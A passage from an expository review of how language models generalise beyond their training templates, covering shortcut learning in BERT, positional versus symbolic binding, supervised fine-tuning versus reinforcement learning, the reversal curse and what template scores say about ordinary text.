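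| *The authors were supported by the tourists* / *The tourists supported the authors* | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| *Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors* / *The banker ran* | Yes | 100 | 3 |

The first two rows are real successes, because BERT learned that shared words aren't enough and applied this to constructions missing from the added data.

In the two passive rows, when all the passives in the added data had the answer "yes", BERT also predicted "yes" for passives whose answer was "no". When they all had the answer "no", it predicted "no" for passives whose answer was "yes", including sentences it had got right before the extra training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned a new shortcut, linking passives with one answer. Something similar probably happened with *because*, since BERT now predicted "no" for almost every clause that followed a word of this type,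 which is right for *unless* but wrong for *because*.

The extra training also helped beyond the templates, on a separate dataset of comparisons such as *the cat is not more nasty than the dog*, which uses different words and a construction that HANS lacks. The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones. However, a researcher who adds only the "no" examples of a construction may teach the model a new shortcut in place of the old one.

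### Planting a shortcut

HANS can only detect shortcuts that someone has thought of. Researchers can instead build a known shortcut into the training data and count how often the model follows it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes six experiments of this kind with small models that learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions, with every result reduced to its last digit.

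In one experiment, the model had to work out an inner expression with the result z, raise z to the fourth power and add a number Y. During training, the researchers chose Y so that the final answer was always z again:

Y = (z − z⁴) mod 10

If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which becomes 1. Y is 3 − 1 = 2, and the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. The model could get this answer by doing the sum or by copying the 3 from earlier in its working. In the test, Y was random. With Y = 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies still outputs 3.

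The researchers compared two models. One could see all its previous working, and the other could see only the current step, where the planted signal wasn't visible. The table gives percentages for four of the six experiments.

| Planted shortcut | Sees everything: correct | Sees everything: follows the shortcut | Sees only the current step: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier result | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
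| Copy a number from a step that doesn't matter | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Add up the positions of certain zeros | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Check whether the answer is at an odd or even position | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

Across all six experiments, the model that saw everything followed the shortcut in 69.7 to 99.3% of test cases. Where the answer could be any of ten digits, random errors would rarely match the shortcut. In the last row, the questions have only two answers and the researchers reversed the link in the test, so every wrong answer counts as following the shortcut. The model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly and therefore followed the shortcut in the other 90.3%. This is still strong evidence, since guessing would give about 50%.

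The last column shows that a model of the same design learned the task well when the shortcut was unavailable. This rules out the explanation that the task was too hard to learn from these examples.

### Why the wrong rule wins

The same study offers an explanation based on *minimum description length*, the principle of choosing the shortest rule that fits the data. Suppose a model has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If no training string is longer than four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits the data and may be shorter than a rule that counts. If so, a learner that follows the principle picks the list and rejects 000111.

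This preference for short rules does no harm on ordinary test data, because a short rule that fits many examples will probably fit new examples from the same source, even if it isn't the intended rule. When the source changes, an unintended rule can fail. The mathematics describes an idealised learner, since real training doesn't measure the length of every rule, but the experimental results matched its predictions.

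A researcher could do the same with the two-colour sentences. For example, every training sentence with a red car could end in *yesterday*, and the only question could be *Was the car red?* In the test, *yesterday* would appear only when the car was some other colour. This would show how readily a model adopts such a cue, but not which shortcut a model had learned from the original sentences, where nobody planted one.

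### Position or content

The tests so far infer the rule from the model's answers. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, looked for it inside the model. They trained a small 12-layer transformer on problems like this one: there is a red circle and a green triangle, the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, so which item is red? The model has to link the colour to the shape and the shape to the item.

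The model learned to do this perfectly with up to eight objects, the most in any training example. With more than eight, its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

*Binding* is the process inside a model that links a property to its object. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) studied how language models do this, and Buzeta and colleagues modelled their retrieval tasks on one of theirs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) distinguished several kinds of binding, two of which matter here:

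- In *positional binding*, the model notes that red is in the first pair and that the circle is also in the first pair, and connects them through the number.
- In *symbolic binding*, the model attaches the colour itself to the shape, so that it can look for whatever is red.

Both rules give the right answer when the model can keep track of the positions. Positional binding fails on longer lists because the model has never had to use a ninth or twentieth position. Buzeta and colleagues shuffled the pairs in training to stop the model from memorising positions. Shuffling prevents the model from learning that red always comes first, but the model can still use "first" as a temporary label within each problem.

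### The interchange test

To find out which kind of binding a model uses, Buzeta and colleagues adopted a test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They run the model on two problems, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. A simplified example shows the idea:

| | List of objects | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Red circle, green triangle, blue square | Which item is red? |
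| Problem 2 | Blue square, red circle, green triangle | Which item is green? |

Suppose we copy the activity that represents the question from problem 2 into problem 1. If the copied activity contains the position of the green object, which is third in problem 2, the model will choose the third object in problem 1, the blue square. If it contains the colour green, the model will choose the green triangle. If it plays no part in the answer, the model will still choose the red circle.

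The text-trained model used positional binding almost exclusively in the last layer. Other tests supported this finding. Buzeta and colleagues could recover each shape's position well from the model's activity at that shape, but they recovered its colour poorly.

### Did the images make the difference?

Buzeta and colleagues then trained the model on pictures of the coloured shapes, followed by more text. As before, no training example contained more than eight objects. The model's accuracy on longer text lists rose from 37.2% to 69.5%, and the interchange test now showed mostly symbolic binding. They argue that pictures discourage positional binding because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image, so its location doesn't help predict the answer.

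A simpler explanation is that training on images gives the model practice with higher position numbers, because it receives each image as a long series of tokens, up to 196 for some image encoders. As a control, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text model with 100 noise tokens between pairs. This raised its accuracy to 57.5%, but binding remained mainly positional. Adding noise training after the image training gave 83.6% accuracy.

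The control does not isolate the effect of the images. According to the appendix, the image-trained models had already gone through the noise training. They had also practised a simpler task, naming the shape that goes with a colour or the colour that goes with a shape, which trains binding directly. The rise from 57.5% to 69.5% could therefore come from the images, this extra task or longer training. The size of the rise is also uncertain. The standard errors are 6.8 and 3.3 points, so if the runs were independent, the 12-point gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors. A text model with the same extra task and the same amount of training, but no images, would be a better comparison.

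The change in binding is harder to dismiss than the gap in accuracy, and it also appears, though more weakly, in larger models. Buzeta and colleagues compared text and image-trained versions of three generations of Qwen, a family of open models. The image-trained version had a higher ratio of symbolic to positional binding in every generation. In Qwen 3, the ratio was 1.82 for the text version and 2.46 for the image-trained version. But the text versions all had ratios above 1, so they already relied more on content than on position.

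Symbolic binding also doesn't guarantee that a model can follow grammar. In the coloured-shapes lists, each colour comes directly before its shape, so the nearest-colour rule always makes the right match. A model could use that rule, store the result symbolically, and still get *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* wrong. To test whether a model follows grammar, a researcher would have to run the interchange test on sentences where the nearest colour describes a different object.

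### Changing how examples are sampled

A model may also fail when the templates, words and rules of the task all stay the same. Zhang and colleagues gave BERT logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules, and it failed when they changed how they generated the puzzles.

A hand-built version of BERT solves every puzzle, so the cause wasn't a lack of capacity. Its first layer reads the facts and rules. Each later layer applies every rule whose conditions the model has already proved. Given *Alice is smart* and *If smart, evil*, one layer adds that Alice is evil, and the next can use that fact. With 12 layers, this model handles up to ten steps of reasoning, and the puzzles need at most six.

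However, training reinforces any change that makes the answers more accurate, and there are easier ways for the model to improve than learning this solution. One is to count the rules, since more rules give more ways to prove a statement. When Zhang and colleagues chose the rules first and then worked out the answers, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules, compared with 49.9% of those with 38.

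To see whether BERT used this clue, they built a balanced training set in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. They then tested the models on puzzles generated the other way, with the answers chosen first. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Training set | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Balanced for the number of rules | 99.6 | 93.1 | 68.1 |

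Balancing one statistic in the training data raised accuracy on the hardest puzzles by almost 11 points, so the clue that statistic provided had been hurting the model's performance. When Zhang and colleagues tested the original model on balanced six-step puzzles, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They attribute the whole drop to the missing clue, but the model trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced puzzles than on the unbalanced ones, so the balanced puzzles seem to be slightly harder in themselves.

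Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT learned statistical features rather than learning to reason. They have good evidence that it learned the features, but they draw too sharp a contrast between the two. The original model scored 99.3% on two-step puzzles from a source it had never seen, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short proofs and used statistics for longer ones. Accuracy was still 68.1% after the number of rules was balanced, and we don't know how much of the remaining gap comes from other statistics.

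### The cost of removing the clues

Balancing a dataset means throwing examples away. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are true, and p is more than half, we can keep all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. To end up with as many puzzles as before, we have to generate this many times the original number:

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

The work required grows quickly when clues combine. Zhang and colleagues give an example that combines the number of facts, the number of rules, and the average length of facts and rules. Length matters because a rule with more conditions is harder to use.

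| Puzzles with | Share that are true | Times as many puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These figures are for single combinations of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided. Balancing only the number of rules, for the 90% of puzzles with at most 80 rules, meant generating 5.6 million puzzles to keep 560,000. Researchers can't balance every statistic that might help a model guess, because nobody can list them all.

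Some of this is easier with the two-colour sets because they are small. In D3,1, for example, a model can do well by answering yes to every question about the object with more adjectives and no to the rest. To remove this clue, the researcher can ask about only one of that object's three properties, along with the single property of the other object. Crossing the two properties with the two objects gives four questions, with one yes and one no for each object. This leaves the other two adjectives in that sentence untested, so the researcher should vary which of the three they ask about across sentences.

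## Varying the templates used in training

Even when the clues in a template are balanced, the model still has only that template to learn from. Chaturvedi and Asher's encoder models fell to between 50% and 54% on D3,3 after fine-tuning on windows and doors. The cause could have been the small size of the models, the fine-tuning method, or the training sentences, which all had one colour per object. If it was the sentences, the problem is easy to fix, because a researcher can write more templates in an afternoon.

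### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Nearly all the fine-tuning described so far is *supervised*. The researcher supplies the right answer to each question, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researcher needs a way to check answers but doesn't have to write them.

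In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards using arithmetic to make 24. The prompt states how to count the jack, queen and king, which were all worth 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave directions such as *north* in training and had to use ones such as *slightly left* in the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the card game and correct steps in the navigation task under the new rules.

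| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The paper's title, which has become a slogan, overstates the results in the table. Reinforcement learning improved the card scores by only three or four points, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. Before reinforcement learning, the models also went through supervised fine-tuning, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format.

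The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspicious for another reason. Only a few directions are permitted, so picking one at random would score higher than 1.3%. A model that kept answering *north* when the only options were words like *left* would score close to zero, even if it could work out the route.

### The false-instruction test

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,981 positions paired with the best move. The training prompts always named the moves *up*, *down*, *left* and *right*, while the test prompts gave them new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

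Both models solved over 90% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. That could mean that they had memorised positions without learning the game, or that they knew the right move and called it by its old name. To find out, Lin and colleagues built a version in which the prompt gives the new names but the scorer accepts only the old ones. Suppose the right move is to the right:

| Model's answer | Ordinary test | False-instruction test |
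|---|---|---|
| *4* (right move, new name) | Correct | Wrong |
| *Right* (right move, old name) | Wrong | Correct |
| *Left* (wrong move, old name) | Wrong | Wrong |

Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles in the false-instruction test and Llama 90%, almost as many as with the original prompt. Both models had learned to play, but also to ignore the list of names. Lin and colleagues argue that this is expected when the instruction is identical in every training example. Only the position of the boxes varies, so nothing else helps the model predict the answer.

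Early in training, the models could follow the instruction and mostly answered with the permitted symbols, but the share of such answers then dropped quickly. Fine-tuning had taught the models an unwanted behaviour, just as RoBERTa-large had learned a shortcut from MNLI.

The explanation doesn't fit every case. When Lin and colleagues ran the same test on the card game, Llama behaved as it had in Sokoban. But Qwen got about a quarter of the hands right when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, and only 1% in the false-instruction test, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule.

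A similar test would work on the two-colour data. Chaturvedi and Asher's encoder models trained only on questions like *Was the window red?*, so they could have learned to ignore every word except the object and the colour. A researcher could ask *Is it false that the car was red?* and score the answers against the key for *Was the car red?* A high score would show that the model had matched the colours correctly but ignored the rest of the question.

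### What varied instructions changed

Lin and colleagues then changed the training data but kept the same method. For each example, they drew four random words, used them as the names of the moves, and listed their meanings in the prompt. The training puzzles all had one box on a six-by-six grid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model and instructions in training | Old names | Numbers as names | Mixed symbols as names | False instructions | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
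|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 98 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Qwen, varied | 91 | 89 | 84 | 0 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Llama, fixed | 92 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 53 | 30 | 8 |
| Llama, varied | 91 | 91 | 85 | 0 | 47 | 18 | 12 |

The models went from never following the new names to nearly always following them. The training names were words, so the numbers and symbols in the test were new to this task. This makes the test stricter than inoculation, where the fine-tuning examples come from the challenge set. The fall to zero in the false-instruction test confirms that the models had started to use the list.

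Training on varied instructions didn't help with harder puzzles. Five of the six scores in the last three columns went down. This makes sense, because the new training data had more names for the moves but no larger grids or extra boxes.

The benefit of varying the templates can be narrow. In the card game, Lin and colleagues trained on several rules, such as counting every face card as 8 or as 9. Llama's score rose from 0% to 64% when the face cards were worth 5 and to 72% when they were worth 7, but reached only 10% when they were worth 12. The model had already calculated with 5 and 7 because they appear on number cards, but it had never calculated with 12. BERT had a similar problem with new ranges of numbers in Rozen and colleagues' experiment.

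Training on worked solutions, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, helped with the harder cases. Qwen solved 57% of the puzzles with two boxes after this training, but only 22% of those with mixed symbols as names. When the training also varied the instructions, it solved 58% of the two-box puzzles and 100% of the mixed-symbol puzzles, and it got 90% of the card hands right when face cards were worth 12.

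Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning with the right data can match or beat reinforcement learning. Their evidence that the data caused models to ignore instructions is strong, because changing only the data fixed the problem. Their comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker. The Llama model they trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the original puzzles, so it was a weak baseline. For every method, they also reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. The supervised models also learned from worked solutions written by a model that had first been trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so their results depended partly on that method.

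### Who writes the answers, and how many

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out another unfairness in the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Their reinforcement-learning model wrote eight answers to each maths problem and learned from all of them, while a supervised model is typically trained on one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different amounts of data and tested it on twelve sets of questions, mostly outside maths. Reinforcement learning had raised the average score on these sets from 33.8 to 43.8 out of 100.

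Supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one answer per problem, about 15,000 in all. It came close when it used 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. It matched reinforcement learning when about 98,000 wrong answers were added, perhaps because a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. The best mixture, which beat reinforcement learning, took 90% of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, so using it requires running reinforcement learning first.

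Part of the gap may come from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, well below guessing. It probably gave its answers in a form that the scorer didn't accept, like the models that output *right* instead of *4*.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to variety. They had a model label the methods used in each solution, found 138, and showed that larger datasets include more of the rare ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper on models that take images as well as text, also focuses on the data and proposes filtering it to close the gap between RL and SFT.

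With a fixed amount of training, however, repeating fewer examples can work better than adding variety. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on worked solutions to maths problems. Over the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave better results than one pass through 20,000, with scores of 59.9% and 46.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Eight passes through all 20,000, in larger batches, gave 63.3%, so variety did help once the model had enough repetition.

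Ren and colleagues also found that scores on other subjects often fall early in training and recover later. A researcher who stops after one pass through the training data may blame supervised fine-tuning for a failure that more training would have fixed. The drop that Chaturvedi and Asher found on D3,3 could be an example, though Ren and colleagues studied long worked solutions, which are harder to learn than yes-or-no answers.

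Training on even a very narrow set of problems can improve a model's performance on other kinds of tasks if the answers show the working. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on solutions to Countdown, a toy game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its score on a coding test from 37.5% to 43.8%. Smaller models gained little from worked solutions and tended to copy their length, so the gains can't be due to the data alone. The training also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

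### A hundred thousand invented people

Lin and colleagues varied the instruction, but a researcher can also vary how the training text states each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) measured the effect in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had one sentence for each of six facts about the person: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each sentence was written from one of about 50 templates, which produced sentences such as *She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ*.

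They trained a small generative model from scratch on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as *What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?*, and tested it on questions about the other half. The biographies contained every fact needed to answer the test questions.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
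| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

The model trained on one biography per person could complete the biographies almost perfectly but could rarely answer a question about them. Adding reworded biographies to the training data improved question answering, and adding biographies with the facts in a different order improved it more.

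Allen-Zhu and Li tested how early in a biography they could read each fact from the model's internal activity. When the model was trained on one biography per person, they could recover the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before it, roughly as "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only the name leaves out those details. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was the easiest fact to retrieve, at 33%. When the model was trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, they could recover all six facts from the activity at the name alone nearly every time.

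Only some of the facts need several wordings. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the biographies for only some of the people, the model also got much better at answering questions about the rest. It had apparently learned to attach facts to names in general.

We can't apply the percentages to the two-colour sets. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text in pretraining, and their fine-tuning couldn't fix a model pretrained on only one version. Their questions also test what a model has stored, whereas *Was the car red?* comes with the sentence that answers it. But a model pretrained on one version fails in the same way as a model that learns that the second word is the car's colour. Both rely on something that happens to be constant in the training text.

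### Thirty wordings in one direction

Adding more wordings of a fact doesn't help a model generalise to a change that none of them include. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as *Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"*. They wrote 30 versions of each fact but always kept the name and the description in the same order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) answered correctly.

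| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, the model was no more likely to name Daphne Barrington than any other invented person. Berglund and colleagues call this failure the *reversal curse*. It persisted when they added other facts to the training data in both orders, although this could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

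The reversal curse concerns facts that a model must recall from training. When the sentence is in the prompt, as in the two-colour tests, models can answer in either direction.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, narrowed down the cause by fine-tuning BERT-large on facts about the same kind of invented celebrities. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so it sometimes has to predict a name from the description that follows. BERT-large answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly, but its score dropped to zero when the researchers never hid the names of the people in the facts. The sentences were the same, so the drop came from changing which words the model had to predict.

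Even then, Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores a fact and its reverse separately, because the activity for the two inside BERT-large was about as different as the activity for two unrelated facts.

One remedy is to train on text in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reversed the word order of the training text but kept names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead added sentences like *The name of Alice is Alice*, which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with one billion parameters then got up to 50% of reverse questions right, compared with almost none before. The added sentences make the model produce *Alice* as an answer, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding, but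 never in response to her husband's name, so the model can learn part of the reverse direction without being trained on it directly.

### The same facts in the prompt

If a model can reverse a fact in its prompt but not one from its training, we can compare the two ways of giving it the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt (*in-context learning*). For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model got worse with very long prompts.

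On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, the model was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose a name that had come after a description somewhere in training, which the right name never had. The score far below chance revealed a shortcut of the kind that HANS exposes.

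They also built datasets from nonsense words, so that nothing from pretraining could help. One has statements like *femp are more dangerous than glon*. Another describes 110 kinds of real animals and objects under invented names, so that *gruds* are dogs and *abmes* are mammals. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin. In the second dataset, fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, and other facts in the dataset may have helped. For example, learning that eagles have wings could also help the model classify them as birds.

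To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write extra training data in two ways:

- It took one sentence at a time and wrote rewordings and reversals of it.
- It read the whole training set together with one document and wrote down what followed from combining them.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as in-context learning, and often better. In effect, the model wrote its own training examples using what it could infer from a prompt.

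This is a practical remedy, but it changes what the reversal test measures. If the extra data include *glon are less dangerous than femp*, the model no longer has to reverse anything in the test. Neither method did well on questions about categories for which the training set gave a single fact, such as which larger category they belonged to. These questions required the model to combine that fact with what it had learned about the larger category.

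### An invented word in sixteen templates

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, provide a small case where we can check exactly which templates were new. They added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. For one such word, every training prompt ended *Give me a [word] answer*, and the answer was usually a single sentence.

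Their score measures how far the word moves the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. Gemma normally averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, so an average of about 22 would score 50%. When a prompt asks for an answer that is *not* [word], they subtract the score from 100.

The experiment compared words trained with one template and words trained with 16, ten positive and six negated, such as *Give me an answer which is not [word]*. A third version also had a penalty that kept the word's numbers from growing too large. The table shows averages for five words.

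| Test prompts | One template | 16 templates | 16 templates and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original template | 101 | 94 | 106 |
| Other templates with one invented word | 75 | 96 | 105 |
| One invented word, negated | 76 | 89 | 91 |
| Two invented words | 52 | 76 | 54 |
| Two invented words, one negated | 80 | 76 | 89 |

The improvement from 76 to 89 with more templates isn't evidence that the model can handle new negated wordings, because both negated prompts in the third row were also among the 16 training templates. The negated scores are also easy to inflate, since a model that ignored the invented word completely would get 100.

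The training set contained no prompts with two invented words. On the positive ones, the score rose from 52 to 76 with the 16 templates, but with the penalty it was only 54. Hewitt and colleagues also trained the words that had 16 templates for about ten times as many steps, so we can't tell how much of any gain came from the templates. Training a word with one template for just as long would show this.

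### Memorising first

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where memorising a single wording helps a model. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise invented facts in the form *Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross*, where [X] is a meaningless symbol that stands for "mother". They then fine-tuned it on some of those facts in one ordinary wording, such as *Who is Gene Finley's mother?*, and tested it on all the facts in ten other wordings.

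The table shows the results for 100 facts about authors.

| Passes in the memorising stage | Facts in the second stage | Recall with [X] after the first stage (%) | Correct with new wordings at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 48 | 35 |
| 6 | 50 | 100 | 89 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 98 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 | 98 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 76 |

The model must have applied the new wordings to the other facts too, because it would have scored 50% if it had learned them only for the 50 facts in the second stage. In the last row, the model saw only one fact in an ordinary question, eight times, and could then answer 76% of the questions about all 100 facts.

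This looks like the opposite of Allen-Zhu and Li's result, where a model that had memorised one version of each biography could barely answer questions. Two differences probably explain the contrast. Wu and colleagues' facts contain only a name, a symbol and an answer, so the model has no other details to tie the answer to. Also, Allen-Zhu and Li's model had been trained only on biographies, while Wu and colleagues' model had already learned English, including many ways of asking who someone's mother is, so it only had to connect [X] with one of them.

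Memorising helped less when the task involved more than a new wording. In the second stage, Wu and colleagues trained the model on the reverse question for some of the facts about mothers. It then answered 26% of the other reverse questions correctly, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% when the fact was in the prompt.

For the two-colour sets, this means that even a perfect score on the training sentences doesn't show that the model can no longer learn to generalise to other constructions. A short second round of training on a new construction might be enough. Testing the model on a construction missing from both rounds would show whether it is.

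### How far the benefit reaches

A template no longer tests generalisation once it is added to the training set. After Chaturvedi and Asher added D2,1 to training, for example, Llama-3-8B's score on that set no longer showed whether the model could handle an unseen number of properties. Training on reversed sentences has the same effect on a reversal test. A new template can also introduce a new shortcut, as happened when the passives that McCoy and colleagues added all had the same answer.

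A researcher who wants to know how much variety helps therefore has to reserve a test before adding any templates, and keep the amount of training fixed. With ten colours, each of the four two-colour constructions in D1,1 gives 90 × 5 = 450 sentences. The colour-last construction could be the reserved test, and the researcher could train three copies of a model on 450 sentences each:

| Training constructions | Sentences from each |
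|---|---|
| Adjectives | 450 |
| Adjectives and relative clauses | 225 |
| Adjectives, relative clauses and colour first | 150 |

If the score on *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* rises from one copy of the model to the next, extra sentences can't be the reason, because all three training sets have the same number. The researcher should repeat the experiment with the constructions added in a different order, since colour-first sentences might help more than relative clauses regardless of when they are added. Even a clear rise would apply only to colour-last sentences with one colour per object. The researcher would need another test set to find out whether the benefit extends to sentences like *The car that was in front of the old dirty house was big and red*, and would have to keep sentences of that kind out of all three training sets.

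## What template scores say about ordinary language

A model that passes a test on a reserved construction has been tested only on sentences that a researcher wrote to a pattern. Few people need a model to answer questions about imaginary cars and houses, so the score matters mainly as evidence of how the model would handle ordinary text.

If a model gets *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* wrong, we might infer that it will also mix up the colours in a witness statement. If it gets the sentence right, we might infer that it will read the statement correctly. These inferences need to be checked separately because either can fail while the other holds. Similarly, a driver who can't park in an empty car park probably can't park on a busy street, but a driver who can park there may still fail on the street.

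### From success on templates to success in use

The inference from success is risky. For example, text-davinci-003 was perfect on negated templates but scored only 61.5% on rewritten stories.

The number of templates also limits what we can conclude from a perfect score. Suppose the five templates in the first two-colour set were a random sample of all the ways to describe two coloured objects. A model that fails on a share f of those ways would pass all five templates with probability (1 − f)⁵, which stays above 5% until f reaches 45%. With 25 random templates, the probability would fall to 5% when f reaches 11%. The real templates are all short and share five scenes, so a perfect score on them is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

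*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) measures how well models trained on template-generated sentences handle sentences written by people. Its dataset, ConTest-NLI, covers eight English constructions that add a meaning of their own. In *She hammered the metal flat*, for example, the construction adds the meaning that the hammering made the metal flat. As in MultiNLI, the model labels how the second of two sentences relates to the first.

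The researchers wrote 8 to 12 templates for each construction and kept the verbs in the test set out of training. The abstract lists 80,000 sentences, while the description of the splits lists 32,000 labelled examples. One of the researchers checked 100 examples and agreed with 94 of the labels, but found many of the examples too easy because the second sentence nearly repeated the first.

The test sentences came from two sets by Scivetti and colleagues (2025). One has typical examples of the eight constructions, and the other has look-alikes such as *A famous emperor buried scholars alive*. This sentence has the same grammatical form as the hammering sentence, but the burial didn't make the scholars alive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the models received ConTest-NLI examples.

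| Model | How it received the examples | Typical sentences | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Three in the prompt | 88 → 91 | 64 → 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 57 → 66 | 33 → 39 |
| Mistral-8B | Fine-tuning | 49 → 63 | 36 → 37 |

The abstract reports a drop from 88% on "naturalistic" data to 64% on "adversarial" data. Those are GPT-4o's scores on the two handwritten sets, so they don't measure how any model does on the templates.

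Fine-tuning on generated sentences clearly improved the two smaller models' performance on typical handwritten sentences. Part of the gain may come from practice with the three labels. Fine-tuning a copy of each model on ordinary sentence pairs would test this. On the look-alikes, both models stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues. But the training data covered the hammering construction and not the burial one, so it did little to teach a model the difference. BERT made a similar error when all the passives added to its training data had the same answer.

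### Do templates and natural tests rank models alike?

Someone who only wants to choose between models doesn't need a template score to match the score on ordinary text. It is enough if both tests put the models in the same order. Researchers measure this with *Kendall's τ*:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* reports it for six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, are synthetic. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, contain questions written by people, which the model has to turn into database queries. The last column converts each average τ into the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

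| Tests compared | Average τ | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two natural splits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Two synthetic splits | 0.22 | 61% |
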